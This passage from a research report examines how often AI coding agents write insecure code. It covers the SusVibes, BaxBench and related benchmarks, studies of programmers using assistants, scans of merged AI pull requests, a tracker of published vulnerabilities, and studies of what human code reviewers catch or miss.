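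Small differences between scores don't mean much even after this correction. Compagna ran one agent ten times on 20 tasks and recommends allowing at least two to three points either way. Endor Labs scored a single March run of GPT-5.4 at 17.3% in its spring report and 21.8% on its June leaderboard. The agent program can matter more, since Fable 5 scored 29% in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code. Still, the rise from 7.8% to about 37% is too large for these effects to explain fully, although some of it may come from remembered fixes that Endor Labs failed to detect.

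### Are people any better at these tasks?

The high failure rates on SusVibes don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Every task comes from a place where a human programmer wrote vulnerable code, and the benchmark leaves out all the features that programmers got right the first time. This selection also unfairly makes the original programmers look worse than Fable 5.1, because they failed every task, while 57% of Fable 5.1's working solutions were insecure.

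The 57% figure covers features with security traps like these, so it is not the rate for ordinary code. If one feature in twenty had such a trap, and agents always wrote the other nineteen safely, about 3% of working solutions (57% of 5%) would be insecure. SusVibes does not estimate how common such features are.

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks can't fairly compare agents with people because they don't recreate the situations in which people introduced the flaws. They built 105 tasks in C and C++ to recreate those situations. Morkonda and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which reached different results. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, while Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference. Asare and colleagues compared code written entirely by AI with human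 code and found it about equally secure.

The SusVibes security tests also check only for the flaw that a programmer once fixed. A solution that passes them may have other vulnerabilities, so "secure" here means only that the code doesn't have that flaw.

### Why other benchmarks give different rates

Scores are much higher on BaxBench, a set of 392 tasks in which the AI builds the server side of a web application from scratch. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote working and secure code for 56.1% of them, according to the April 2026 BaxBench leaderboard that Compagna cites. The same model scored 10.1% in the League when it ran in Claude Code.

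Compagna attributes the difference mainly to the kind of work. Someone adding a feature to an existing project has to understand code that other people wrote, and a line that looks harmless may be unsafe because of something in another file. Building a new application requires much less of this. BaxBench also covers only 13 kinds of weakness, compared with 72 in the League's 179 tasks, and SusVibes includes only tasks on which a programmer has already made a security mistake.

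Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *SecureVibe* by running one small model, Qwen 3.5 35B, in the same agent program on both kinds of task. On tasks resembling BaxBench's, 34% of its solutions worked and 18% both worked and were secure, so a little over half of the working code was secure. On tasks made by the SusVibes method, which involve existing projects, 58% worked but only 13% both worked and were secure, less than a quarter of the working code.

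Results from other security companies also show a gap between working and secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study, paid for by Checkmarx, in which four recent models attempted 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. Between 83% and 95% of their solutions worked, but only 24% to 36% also avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to provoke. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this was true of Veracode's checks in October 2026, with Claude and GPT-6 models doing best. Endor Labs, Checkmarx and Veracode all sell products for finding such flaws, but Zhao's university team found a similar gap.

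The measured rate also depends on how flaws are detected. Morkonda and colleagues gave 81 programming requests to each of seven older AI tools and scanned the resulting code with CodeQL, which looks for dangerous patterns without running the program. They also asked GPT-4o to look for weaknesses that CodeQL couldn't detect. All seven tools produced vulnerable code. When asked for a web page that returns an image file, Google's Gemini wrote code that an attacker could exploit with `../`, while IBM's watsonx used a standard function that prevents this. Such scans can raise false alarms, and they include code that doesn't work. SusVibes counts code as secure only if it also works, and its security tests check how the code behaves when run.

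### Why agents stop too early

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the logs of agents working on SusVibes. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, which writes secure code less often, on tasks where both had produced working code. In each log they marked whether the agent had planned for the relevant security risk, written code to guard against it, and tested that protection. Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test effectively. The researchers conclude that such agents stop once the functional tests pass because they haven't recognised that the task has further requirements.

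A log from Compagna gives an example of successful planning. Fable 5.1 had to restore the page that displays the error log in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original version served the error log as a plain file, so anyone on the network could read it without logging in. The agent spent its first 38 steps reading the code. At step 24 it noted that files served this way bypass the login check, and it then built a page that required a login, which no functional test would have made it do.

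Wang and colleagues' evidence from the logs is only correlational. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, passing the security tests had a correlation of 0.47 with writing a protection, 0.29 with planning and a weak 0.20 with testing. Writing the right protection unsurprisingly has the strongest link, because it is nearly the same thing as having secure code.

The researchers also trained Qwen only on examples of secure solutions. Its share of working code on new SusVibes-style tasks rose from 58.3% to 62.0%, but its share of code that was both working and secure fell from 13.3% to 9.3%. The model seems to have learned how to build features without learning to look for risks. The researchers then compared two training sets of about 1,650 examples each, one of which included about 200 examples of planning for risks and writing security tests. With those examples, 12.7% of solutions were working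 and secure, compared with 10.0% without them, although the untrained model had done as well. On BaxBench-style tasks, the shares were 32.2% with the examples and 24.1% without them, both well above the untrained model's 18.5%.

A further stage of training improved the model's results on SusVibes more. In this stage, the model attempted tasks without hints and learned to imitate the choices it would have made if it had known the risk. On 78 tasks involving kinds of weakness absent from its training, the share of its solutions that were both working and secure rose from 7.7% to 19.2%. Most of the gain came from an increase in the share of solutions that worked, from 20.5% to 38.5%. The share of working solutions that were secure rose less, from 37.5% to 50%.

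### What reminders gain and cost

The SusVibes results come from agents that were already told to think about security. Zhao and colleagues gave every agent a general reminder, and Endor Labs asks agents to follow security best practices. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger prompts on Claude 4 Sonnet. With one, the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list before coding, and with the other, the researchers told it which kind of weakness the task involved. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

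| Prompt | Working solutions, of 186 | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 | 84 |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses first | 93 | 27 | 66 |
| Researchers name the weakness | 103 | 28 | 75 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that both prompts made the agent's code work less often, and conclude that such hints don't solve the problem. Their results could also support a more favourable reading. When the agent picked likely weaknesses first, it produced 13 fewer working solutions but 18 fewer that worked and were insecure. Many organisations would accept that exchange, because functional tests reveal when a solution doesn't work, so a programmer can try again, but they don't reveal a vulnerability. The net gain of five solutions that were both working and secure is less certain, because it is about the size of the variation between runs.

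The agent was poor at predicting which security weakness a task involved. It picked seven kinds per task on average, when most tasks involved only one, and still missed the right one at least a third of the time. Even when the researchers told it which weakness the task involved, 75 of 103 working solutions were insecure. An agent that knows a task involves a weakness such as information exposure still has to find where in a large project the exposure could occur.

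Naming the weakness helped more on BaxBench, where it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 56.1% to 68.6%. But in practice someone would have to know the risk beforehand, and they could then also write a security test for it.

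## What flaws remain in AI-written code that people accepted?

Benchmarks such as SusVibes measure what an AI writes when nobody intervenes. In practice, a person usually looks at the code before it is used and could remove some flaws. Researchers have studied how many flaws remain by watching programmers work with an assistant, scanning AI-written changes that projects merged, and tracing published vulnerabilities back to the code that caused them.

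### Early experiments with assistants

The two best-known experiments date from 2022, when assistants completed short passages of code and could not run a whole project as agents do now. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly university students, up to two hours for five small programming tasks. They randomly chose 33 people who could query an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and copy its answers. The other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of people whose answer had no security mistakes.

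| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file only if it is in a given folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write out a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The third task is almost the same as the file function that exposed Bob's salaries, but its instructions included the requirement missing there, that the function must not allow access to files outside the folder "/safedir". Even so, only 4 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a fully secure answer, compared with 4 of the 14 without it. One participant first got a function that opened any file, then asked the assistant to make it refuse files outside the folder. The assistant added a check that the path started with "/safedir", which is one of the faulty repairs on MITRE's list,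 and the participant accepted it.

People with the assistant gave correct answers less often on the encryption task (67% against 79%), the signing task (55% against 64%) and the database task (52% against 64%). On the file task, the two groups did not clearly differ (15 of 33 answers opened files correctly with the assistant, and 5 of 14 without it). But only 2 of the 15 working answers written with the assistant were fully secure, against 3 of the 5 written without it. People who solved the file task securely either already knew that they had to work out where the path really leads or learned it from the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched less.

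On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answer was secure than people without it. Among those who had it, people who trusted it more tended to write less secure answers. On the file task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. Trust may not have caused the mistakes, since someone who knows how to handle paths safely can also see that the assistant doesn't. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

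Some participants tested whether their code worked but not whether it was secure. One asked the AI for code to sign a message, added a missing import after seeing an error, wrote tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. The code was still insecure, and tests of whether signing works would not have revealed that.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Perry and colleagues write there that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". When they pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% in those odds to no effect. In the same analysis, no single task showed a significant difference after they corrected for testing several tasks. One figure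 in the paper also seems to be an error. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote database code open to *SQL injection*, where an attacker runs commands on the database by entering them in an input field, but their own breakdown of answers puts the second figure at 21%.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little or no harm from AI suggestions. The researchers asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory often create vulnerabilities. The students had two weeks and worked on their own computers. Half saw suggestions from a less powerful Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers then read all the programs together, without knowing which group each came from, and spent 66 person-hours marking the security bugs.

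Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the AI's suggestions raised the number of severe bugs per line by more than 10%, a margin they borrowed from medical trials. They could rule out an increase that large for functions that compiled, meaning they could be turned into a runnable program (p = 0.04), but narrowly couldn't for functions that also passed the basic functional tests (p = 0.06). On average, the assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line, by up to 22%. Counting bugs per function gives a slightly different impression.

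| | With suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 204 | 139 |
| Severe bugs in those functions | 451 | 290 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Severe bugs per function that passed the tests | 2.24 | 2.14 |

The assisted students produced 47% more functions that compiled, but also 56% more severe bugs. Whether the extra bugs count as harm depends on whether someone would have written the extra functions anyway. The last two rows are more worrying for anyone who relies on functional tests, because in both groups the functions that passed the tests had as many severe bugs as those that only compiled.

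Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted group's bugs came from. The students typed 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs, while suggestions supplied 34% of the code and 36% of the bugs, so the two sources were about equally buggy. Bugs also passed between the students and the assistant. Twenty-four students made a mistake that could let the program keep using an item's name after releasing the memory that holds it. For 17 of them, the mistake first appeared in a suggestion. The other seven made it themselves, and the assistant then suggested it back to five of them.

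The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues also saw no clear harm on their one task in C, where people with the assistant did slightly better. They attribute this partly to participants solving an easier version of the task, for instance by leaving out the commas. The studies also used different measures, and code can have few bugs per line without being fully secure. The samples were small enough that the assistant could have caused moderate harm in Perry's tasks and had little or no effect in Sandoval's.

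The assistant may have done more harm in Perry's Python tasks because it removed the reason to search the web. A secure answer there often depended on one fact that a search could supply, such as which library to use or how to resolve a path, but the assistant gave a working answer straight away. Writing a safe shopping list program in C requires care with every pointer, and people without an assistant lacked that care too. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

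### Flaws in changes that projects merged

In both experiments, the person writing the code also decided whether to accept it, and nobody would have to deal with its flaws later. In an established project, maintainers decide whether to accept a pull request, and they have to deal with any flaws in the code they merge. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started with 33,596 pull requests that five AI agents had made to open-source projects with more than 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. They used keywords and then an AI model to pick out 675 that concerned security. Projects had merged 354 of these and closed 219 without merging, and 102 were still open.

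For each request, the researchers ran Semgrep, a scanner of the same kind as CodeQL, on the project before and after the change, and counted only new findings. Of the 675 requests, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new finding. These requests were mostly attempts to improve security, so a request could fix one security flaw and introduce another.

Rabbi and colleagues report the percentage of requests with findings for each agent and outcome. Converting these percentages to counts shows how closely the maintainers' decisions corresponded to these flaws.

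| Agent | Merged requests with a finding | Rejected requests with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5 of 22 | 1 of 9 |
| Copilot | 13 of 110 | 15 of 103 |
| Cursor | 3 of 27 | 3 of 15 |
| Devin | 15 of 74 | 10 of 76 |
| OpenAI Codex | 15 of 121 | 0 of 16 |
| All | 51 of 354 (14.4%) | 29 of 219 (13.2%) |

Merged requests were about as likely as rejected ones to contain a finding. Maintainers merged 64% of the closed requests that had findings and 61% of those that had none. If a finding counts as a fault, the false acceptance rate was 64%, and approval multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.04. Allowing for chance, the true factor could plausibly be between about 0.87 and 1.24. Even the lower figure is far above one third, the factor for the imaginary reviewer who accepts 30% of wrong work and 90% of correct work.

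Counting findings instead of requests would make maintainers look much better at screening out flaws. Semgrep reported 853 findings, and at least 421 of them were in 15 rejected Copilot requests. Most of those 421 concerned inefficient *regular expressions*, text-matching patterns that an attacker can exploit to make a program run for a very long time. The request with the most findings had 109, and its project rejected it. So maintainers may well reject requests with dozens of findings, but a typical affected request had three.

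Path traversal, the flaw in the file function, accounted for 87 findings, at least 57 of them in merged requests. It was the most common type in the merged work of Copilot, Devin and Codex. Reviewers might miss it more easily than a change full of bad patterns, since a single ordinary-looking line can cause it.

The requests that were still open had findings more often, in 24 of 102. Maintainers may have had doubts about some of these and put off deciding. Open and rejected requests together had findings in 16.5% of cases, close to the 14.4% among merged requests.

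### What the scan can't show

Nobody tested the Semgrep findings by trying to exploit them, so some may be false alarms. For example, when code builds a path from a user's input, the scanner can't always tell whether earlier code has already restricted that input. If most findings were false alarms, similar shares of merged and rejected pull requests would have findings even if maintainers had caught every real flaw. Semgrep also misses some flaws, especially omissions such as a login check that nobody wrote. The true share of flawed merges could therefore be higher or lower than 14.4%.

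Rejection is also a poor measure of what maintainers thought of the code. Rabbi and colleagues read the discussion of all 219 rejected requests and found no explanation for 38.8% of them. Another 12.3% had been inactive for too long, 5.0% duplicated another fix, and 3.2% existed only to trigger the project's automated tests. Only 10.5% were rejected because they introduced bugs or broke something that other code relied on. Many of the rejected requests may therefore have been good, which would weaken any link between rejection and flaws. This doesn't affect the 14.4% figure, which depends only on what projects merged.

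An AI model chose the requests, which adds some uncertainty too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its choices by hand, and the paper gives their agreement as 0.79 in one place and 0.62 in another, where 1 is perfect. The requests date from before August 2025, and newer agents write secure code more often on benchmarks. Rabbi and colleagues did not scan human-written requests, so their results don't show whether maintainers would have caught more flaws in a colleague's work.

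### Did better writing win approval?

Rabbi and colleagues used a trained classifier to mark whether each of 2,823 commit messages stated both what the change did and why. Of the messages that did, 45.6% belonged to merged requests, compared with 58.0% of the others. If maintainers approved whatever read well, the requests with better explanations should have been merged more often, though commit messages are only one way to test this idea.

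Most of the gap comes from two agents, so it doesn't mean that good messages put maintainers off. Codex wrote mostly poor messages and got most of its requests merged, while Devin wrote mostly good ones and often failed to get its requests merged. For the other three agents together, the merge rates were nearly the same, at 47.9% for requests with good messages and 49.8% for the rest. Within Codex's own work, requests with good messages did slightly better, at 95.8% against 88.5%.

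The result is evidence against the idea that fluent writing wins approval, but it covers only commit messages. Messages that give a reason are more informative, not necessarily more polished, and maintainers may judge a request by its code or description without reading each commit message. Other factors predicted acceptance better. Requests were more likely to be accepted if the submitter had a good record in the project, and in projects that merged most requests. Requests that changed tests had about half the odds of acceptance, after adjusting for the other factors. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the AI's tests were unconvincing, but such requests may also have been harder to judge.

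Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied the same collection of 33,596 requests, but they used a broader list of keywords to find security-related ones and read all 2,598 candidates themselves, keeping 1,293. Projects had merged 61.5% of the closed requests in this set, almost the same share as in Rabbi's selection (61.8%). They had merged 77.3% of the agents' other requests, and 79.2% of security-related requests by people in some of the same projects.

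The size of the requests explains most of the gap between the agents' security work and their other work, so the gap is only weak evidence that maintainers are especially strict about security. Siddiq and colleagues divided the requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions, which they used as a measure of size.

| Length of description | Security requests merged | Other requests merged |
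|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Three quarters of the security requests were in the longest group, where projects merged far fewer requests of either kind. If the agents' other requests had had the same mix of lengths, and projects had still merged each length at the same rate, they would have merged 66.1% of them, and the gap would have been 4.6 percentage points instead of 15.8. Siddiq and colleagues emphasise that the unadjusted gap is 3.7 times the 4.3-point gap for human-written requests. The adjusted gap is about the same as the human one, although adjusting the human gap for length might shrink it too.

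Rejected security pull requests also had longer titles and changed more lines. Requests with longer explanations were not accepted more often, but long descriptions often accompany large changes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Claude Code's security pull requests had a median description of 421 words and a merge rate of 58.6%, compared with 42 words and 86.6% for Codex's.

Maintainers seem to have given security requests more attention. These requests received an average of 2.5 comments and took a median of 3.9 hours to close, while other requests received an average of 1.0 and took a median of under seven minutes. But Siddiq and colleagues did not scan any code, so they can't tell whether the extra attention led to better decisions. Comparing the two studies gives little sign that it did. Devin's security requests took a median of about 24 hours to close and Codex's about four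 minutes, yet Rabbi's scan had findings in 20% of Devin's merged requests and 12% of Codex's. However, Codex's requests were probably smaller and simpler, and a developer who had asked for the change may have read it before opening the request. The time to close also includes time when nobody was looking at the code.

### From published vulnerabilities back to the AI

A scanner's warning might never matter, but some flaws in AI-written code have become published vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public website from the university's Systems Software & Security Lab, tracks them. As of March 24, 2026, it listed 78 vulnerabilities that AI-written code had introduced since May 2025, and rated 43 of them high or critical in severity. (News reports from that month give a slightly earlier count of 74.)

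The Vibe Security Radar collects public security advisories and looks for the commit, or recorded code change, that fixed each vulnerability. It then uses *git blame*, a standard tool that shows which commit last changed each line of a file, to find where the faulty lines came from. Many AI tools leave a signature in their commits, for example by being listed as a co-author, and the radar checks for the signatures of 40 such tools. Finally, it uses a language model to analyze the fix and assess whether the AI's commit caused the vulnerability.

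For the file function, the fix would replace the line that joins the folder, user and file name into a path. Git blame would show which commit added that line, and if the commit carried Claude Code's signature, the language model would check whether the line caused the leak. If a person had later reformatted the line, git blame could show the reformatting commit instead, and the radar might miss the AI's part in the leak.

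In a very similar case from the list, OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, downloaded media files from the messaging service Feishu and put an identifier supplied by the service directly into a file path. An attacker who controlled the identifier could use `../` to write files outside the intended temporary folder. Another OpenClaw flaw involved symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. Perry and colleagues had found that people with an AI assistant were especially likely to overlook symbolic links on the file task.

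The count is a lower bound mainly because AI involvement is easy to miss. Claude Code always signs its commits, but the suggestions Copilot makes as a programmer types leave no trace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The radar therefore can't be used to rank tools. Eight of its ten most recent entries in March involved Claude Code, but that may only be because it signs its commits. People can also remove signatures. Hanqing Zhao, one of the lab's researchers, gave OpenClaw as an example in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. The project has more than 300 security advisories and seems to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimated that the true total was 5 to 10 times the radar's count, or roughly 370 to 740 vulnerabilities at the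 time, but he extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

The radar also has to start from a public fix, and only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned came with one. It includes almost no closed-source software. It may also overcount, since git blame can pick the wrong commit and the language model can misjudge the cause, but these errors are probably few compared with the cases that leave no trace.

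The 0.17% figure (78 of 46,831) may understate how many vulnerabilities AI causes, because it treats every case without an AI signature as human-written. Judging how risky AI-written code is would also require knowing how much of it projects had accepted and how many vulnerabilities the same amount of human-written code contains. Infosecurity Magazine reports 6 new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, but the rise could come from more people using AI tools that sign their work, more people searching for flaws, or a few heavily examined projects. OpenClaw alone accounted for five of the ten most recent entries.

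## What do human code reviewers look at, and what do they miss?

The maintainers in Rabbi's data merged AI-written changes with and without scanner findings at about the same rate, but their decisions don't show what they looked at. Other researchers have categorized reviewers' comments, traced security flaws to the reviews that missed them, and recorded reviewers' eye movements. Much of this work is older than AI coding tools, so it shows what review could do when people wrote all the code.

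### What reviewers found before AI

Programmers say they review code mainly to find defects, but most of the defects they find don't affect what the software does. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, sorted 759 defects from 32 reviews by professionals and students. About 75% affected only how easily someone could understand or change the code later. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, found the same split among more than 1,400 changes that reviewers prompted. At Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* found that reviews were less about defects than developers expected and also spread knowledge within the team. Another Microsoft study, which *The End of Code Review* cites, concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic.

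These shares are based only on what reviewers found, so they don't measure how much reviewers missed. If reviewers raise 30 points about naming and layout and 10 about bugs, a quarter of their points are about bugs, whether the code had 10 bugs or 100.

Estimates of how many bugs reviewers miss vary widely. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved changes. At IBM, reviewers found 82% of the known defects in one product, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). They found 38 defects per thousand lines, while unit tests found 8. But IBM used formal inspections, which included preparation, a meeting and follow-up. Most teams now use a lighter process, in which colleagues read each change on screen in their own time. People can evidently find many bugs by reading,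 but the IBM figure is weak evidence of what a quick look at a pull request would catch.

### Which security flaws get past reviewers?

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which the reviewers approved one that was found later. All the reviews came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. The table shows some of the 15 kinds of flaw.

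| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Not releasing a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Calculating something wrongly, such as a size in memory | 65 | 17 |
| Not checking input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Not controlling access properly | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers mostly caught flaws visible in a few lines of code. For example, the C function `strcpy` copies text without checking that it fits in the space available, and a reviewer who knows this can spot the risk from the name alone. Reviewers mostly missed flaws they could find only by running the code or understanding much more of the program. The file function that exposed Bob's salaries has this second kind of flaw, because it uses a file name supplied by the user without checking it.

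Many of the flaws reviewers miss are omissions, such as a missing check. A reviewer can recognise a bad line from memory, but to notice a missing one they first have to think of the requirement it would have met. Review tools don't help much, since they highlight the lines a change adds or removes, and the missing check may belong in a file the change doesn't touch.

Paul and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used git blame to trace flaws back to their origin. Many security fixes only add a check, so there was no faulty line to look up, and they had to look up the lines on either side of the added check.

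Some omissions are easy to spot, though. Reviewers caught 71 of the 75 cases where the code failed to release a resource. This may be because a line that opens a file reminds the reader that another line should close it, whereas nothing in the file function reminds the reader that `../` exists.

Paul and colleagues collected the two groups differently, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. They found the caught flaws by searching review comments for 105 keywords, including `strcpy` and similar function names, and took the missed flaws from the project's list of fixed security bugs. If a reviewer let a risky `strcpy` through and it never caused trouble, it would appear in neither group, so the zero in the first row doesn't mean that reviewers catch every one. The figure of 374 out of 890 also isn't the share of flaws that reviewers miss. The comparison between kinds of flaw is more reliable,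 but the true differences could be smaller.

Reviewers were also more likely to miss a flaw when the change covered more directories, which was the strongest predictor in the statistical model. They were more likely to catch it when the review took longer or the change was meant to fix a bug. Adding reviewers made no clear difference. Reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw, which surprised Paul and colleagues. Perhaps projects give experienced people the hardest changes, or so many changes that they have less time for each.

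### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

A reviewer may miss a security flaw because they can't recognise it or because they aren't thinking about security. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, separated these causes by giving 150 people the same 160 lines of Java, which registered users for a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly.

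The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no special instructions, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Two of those three also got a checklist. One checklist was general and had 22 items, and the other had seven items chosen to fit the code. Both included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
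|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a short checklist | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, participants found 12% of the flaws without being told to look for security problems, and 54% with a one-sentence instruction to do so. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds. Checklists brought no significant further improvement.

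Both flaws were visible on the screen, yet 32 of the 33 people without instructions missed the password in the log. Nine said they had been concentrating on something else, one of whom had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The one person who found the password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake. The most common explanation for missing the use of MD5 was a lack of knowledge. Three participants said finding such a flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed that someone would assess security separately.

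The instruction doesn't give reviewers knowledge they lack, which may be why people who received it still missed almost half the flaws. It also may have worked partly because it hinted that there was a flaw to find. A reviewer who gets the same reminder every day, usually for code with no such flaw, might start ignoring it. Because everyone saw flawed code, the experiment shows that the instruction lowered the false acceptance rate, but not whether it would also lead reviewers to reject more good code.

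### Do people read AI-labelled code more carefully?

An "AI-generated" label might also make reviewers more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code before AI assistants were common, and the researchers had added some faults. For each participant, the researchers labelled parts of two files as written by a fictional chatbot. The labelled files varied between participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without labels.

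The eye tracker measured how long participants' eyes rested on the code and how far they jumped between rests. Shorter jumps usually mean closer reading. Participants spent longer on labelled code, especially when it was complex. On one six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent without it. On a 25-line passage, it added 15 seconds, or 60%. It made little difference for very short passages. The jumps were the same length with or without the label, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but were no more thorough.

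This is a narrow measure of thoroughness. If people look at code for 60% longer and their eyes move in equally long jumps, they must be pausing for longer or going over the code again. Either might help them find a fault, but the researchers didn't count how many of the added faults each person found. They also told participants that nobody would assess their performance.

Distrust also may not explain all of the extra time. The label highlighted the code and included the request that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants used this request in their review. Some looked back and forth between the two to see if they matched. Participants might have done the same with a colleague's code if it had come with a highlighted description.

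In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for untidy code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A label can therefore draw some reviewers' attention away from errors. An earlier eye-tracking study, which Khojah and colleagues cite, found that people looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written the change. Looking more at the tests would not help reviewers find a flaw like the one in the file function, whose test passed.

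Some evidence suggests that labeling code as AI-generated helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers worked on short pieces of AI-generated code. When told where the code came from, the developers searched and checked more and were better at repairing it. However, unlike a reviewer, someone asked to repair code already knows that something is wrong with it.

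In some workplaces, disclosing AI use may no longer affect how reviewers judge code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant rated four pieces of code, most of which had planted bugs. The researchers varied whether the code was attributed to a junior or a very senior engineer, and whether that engineer was said to have used AI. Only seniority affected the ratings. Some of Khojah's participants likewise said they check senior colleagues' work less thoroughly.

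### Switching to the "human" patch

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether labelling a patch as human-written changes what people accept. They showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with two proposed repairs (patches). GPT-4o had written one patch in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, but participants didn't know this. Participants chose the patch they thought was better and explained why. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again. After removing people who failed attention checks or didn't consent to the use of their data, they analysed 372 choices by 79 students and all 14 professionals.

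Before hearing who had supposedly written the patches, participants mentioned security in 45% of their explanations, how easy the patch was to understand in 36%, how well it handled errors and unusual input in 31%, and how easy it would be to maintain in 20%. Professionals mentioned ease of understanding most often (43%) and security less often (27%). At the end, 86% of participants said readability had influenced their choices, and 82% said the same of code comments.

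Readability was a sensible way to choose between the patches, because the researchers had checked that every patch removed the vulnerability. Participants also knew that both patches had passed the relevant tests, and Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals therefore took security for granted. Assuming that code is secure because it passes tests would be risky with the coding agents on SusVibes, where most solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure.

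One of the four vulnerabilities shows how a readable repair can be wrong. The program extracted files from an archive and checked that each destination began with the name of the permitted folder. Such a check would let someone allowed into `/srv/files/alice` also write to `/srv/files/alice2`, because both paths begin with `/srv/files/alice`.

The table shows how often participants changed their minds after hearing who had supposedly written the patch they chose.

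| Supposed author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 of 158 | 2 of 28 | 32 of 186 (17%) |
| A person | 10 of 158 | 2 of 28 | 12 of 186 (6%) |

Participants switched almost three times as often when told that an AI had written the patch they chose as when told that a person had. Since 12 switched even when told that a person had written it, the AI label probably accounts for about 20 of the 32 switches. Participants kept the supposed AI patch 83% of the time, and in most of their second explanations they didn't mention who had written either patch. The professionals showed no sign of bias, but with only 28 choices in each row, even a large effect could have gone unnoticed.

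These switches can't have improved security, because both patches in each pair worked. Participants who switched were reacting to a false statement about the author and had learned nothing new about the code. Their suspicion is the opposite of automation bias, and of the small extra deference that Goulas and colleagues saw when teachers believed an AI had set a score. It is no safer, though, if reviewers don't know what to check. Being told that an AI wrote the code doesn't help them with that, whereas Braz's instruction worked because it specified the kind of problem to look for.

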